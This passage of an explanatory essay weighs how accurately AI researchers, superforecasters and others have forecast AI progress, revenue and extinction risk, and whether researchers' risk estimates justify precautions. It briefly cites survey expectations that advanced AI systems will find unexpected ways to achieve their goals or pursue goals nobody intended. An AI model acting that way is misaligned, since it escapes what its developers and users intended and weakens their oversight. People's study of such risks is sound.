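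| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of expert work | Median LEAP expert | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Median of the 421 | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
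| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | Median of the 421 | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | Median of the 421 | 2% by end of 2025 | About 0.6% |

Some forecasters have overestimated the overall pace of AI progress. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later revised the figure to about 75 percent.

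Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters is weak evidence about AI researchers, because most of LEAP's experts work outside computer science. The order also varies with the question. In spring 2026, FRI found that the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years sooner than the median expert did.

The errors aren't independent, either. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue. People who guessed that it wouldn't then underestimated progress on every test, so their many wrong answers may come from a single mistake. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

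Still, this record suggests that the 2047 date for HLMI is more likely to be too late than too early. The main reason for doubt is that HLMI includes physical work, and the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about how soon machines would fold laundry.

### Can scaling produce AGI?

In the AAAI survey published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. AI has improved enormously since then, so anyone who gave that answer because they expected progress to stall within a year or two was wrong.

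The answer was about scaling as one route to AGI, so the progress doesn't refute it. Todd attributes recent progress to larger training runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), more computation while a model works on an answer, and software that lets models act as agents. A respondent could reasonably say that by scaling they meant only the first of these. Another could reply that all four already existed in early 2025 and that developers have mostly done more of each.

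Success in mathematics also does not show that AI has the breadth that AGI requires. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether the Riemann proof is the beginning of superintelligence. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, giving the model immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded, which few jobs offer.

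The AAAI question also didn't ask about timing. A researcher can believe that AGI needs a new idea and that someone will have the idea next year. If that happened, AGI would arrive much sooner than most people expected, and the 76 percent would still have been right. They would clearly be wrong if developers reached AGI just by enlarging the systems of early 2025, but their forecast becomes harder to judge every time developers change their methods.

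### From speed to danger

Researchers underestimated how fast AI would improve, but that doesn't mean they also underestimate how dangerous it is. The danger depends on whether people can control very capable systems and what they choose to do with them, and a high score on a mathematics test is weak evidence about either. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which is a reason to raise an estimate of the risk, but it could also provide better tools for finding flaws in AI systems. The record doesn't show which effect is larger.

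Estimates of extinction risk can't be scored in time to be useful, because an extinction would leave nobody to learn from the score, and years without one are only weak evidence about the risk. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of extinction over a century at 5 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent, with the risk spread evenly over time. If someone considers both groups equally credible today and 25 years pass without an extinction, their confidence in the first group should fall only from 50 to 49.7 percent.

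Forecasts about the causes of danger are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In 2023, only 20 percent of AI Impacts' respondents thought that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would more likely than not be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Eighty-two percent thought that some advanced systems in 2043 would probably find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. If both forecasts prove correct, that will be some evidence that researchers understand how AI could go wrong, but it won't show whether the chance of extinction is 5 percent or 0.5 percent.

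The median forecaster in the survey that Epoch AI analyzed gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did. A single event can't refute a 30 percent forecast, but many forecasters who explained their answers had doubted that AI could meaningfully help non-experts with such weapons, and Epoch AI concludes that they were wrong.

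Three-quarters of these people put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI above 10 percent, so even people who worry about AI can underestimate a dangerous ability. However, OpenAI's rating describes what a model could help someone do, and whether an attack actually happens depends on much else.

The same survey shows that a good short-term record reveals little about long-term judgment. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later, so a year of results didn't show which group is right about HLMI.

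### Does building AI make someone an expert on its effects?

O'Donovan and colleagues object to giving researchers' forecasts special weight. They have a point, because someone who can train a model doesn't necessarily know how employers, voters or armies will use it. Grace and colleagues concede much of this, noting that specialists in other fields have often forecast poorly.

The forecasts for 2025 give the objection some support. The 421 forecasters, most of whom had some experience in AI, came close on the results of several technical tests, but they predicted about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Estimating the risk of extinction involves the largely technical question of whether an AI system will pursue goals that nobody intended, and it also requires judging how companies behave, including whether one would release such a system anyway. Researchers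 should have an advantage on the technical question, though a smaller one than readers might expect, because many know little about the main ideas in AI safety.

O'Donovan and colleagues also cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed. He called this pattern the "certainty trough". An engineer who has watched a test go wrong knows how fragile the results are, which a manager may not learn from the final report.

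The UCL team think their survey supports this idea. It shows that researchers disagree with each other, but each of them can still be quite sure of their own view. Researchers were much less likely than the public to answer "don't know" to the question about training data, but that isn't a fair test, because the public is much more than one step removed from the research. A proper test would ask researchers, managers and investors the same questions and compare how confident individuals in each group are.

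Even if MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, it isn't much of a reason to ignore researchers. People who know a technology's weaknesses and admit their doubts are more useful than confident people who don't know those weaknesses. The pattern is a better argument against relying on company leaders, who also have money at stake. By Todd's account, though, their forecasts of AI's abilities were more accurate than anyone else's.

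Grace and colleagues reply that researchers are still among the people best placed to make educated guesses. The obvious alternative is superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction from AI far lower than AI experts do. But by Todd's scoring, superforecasters were worse than experts at predicting AI's progress. That doesn't discredit their estimates of risk, for the same reason that researchers' underestimates of progress don't discredit theirs, but it removes the main reason to prefer superforecasters.

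Specialized AI systems may become another alternative. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody knows how far that skill extends to other kinds of question. Questions about human extinction are very different from ordinary ones because there are no past cases to learn from.

No group is clearly better placed than researchers to make these forecasts, but researchers' forecasts can still be poor. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate. This happens when people err in different directions, so that their errors cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove an error that they share, however many people are surveyed. In December 2024, for example, a survey of more than a thousand researchers produced a forecast for mathematics that was wrong by almost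 thirty years.

A more modest argument is that governments should take precautions if many informed people see a real chance of disaster, even if the numbers are imprecise. Whether this argument works depends on how imprecise they are. Suppose a safety measure would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction. If researchers put the risk at 5 percent and are right, the measure would prevent about four million expected deaths. If that figure is ten times too high, the measure would still prevent about 400,000, which most governments would consider worth a great deal of money.

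But if a change of answer format lowered researchers' estimates as much as it lowered the public's, their median would be about 1 in 12 million, and the same measure would prevent about seven expected deaths. The argument for precaution still holds if the estimates are off by a factor of ten, but not if they are off by that much. Someone who rejects it has to be confident that the risk is that small, and neither the doubts about researchers' expertise nor their record so far justifies that confidence.

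The argument is also stronger for some precautions than for others. More safety research would cost little compared with what companies spend on AI, so it makes sense across most of the range of risk estimates. A long halt to AI development could delay medical advances that would save many lives, so the case for a halt depends much more on whether the risk is nearer 5 percent or 0.5 percent.
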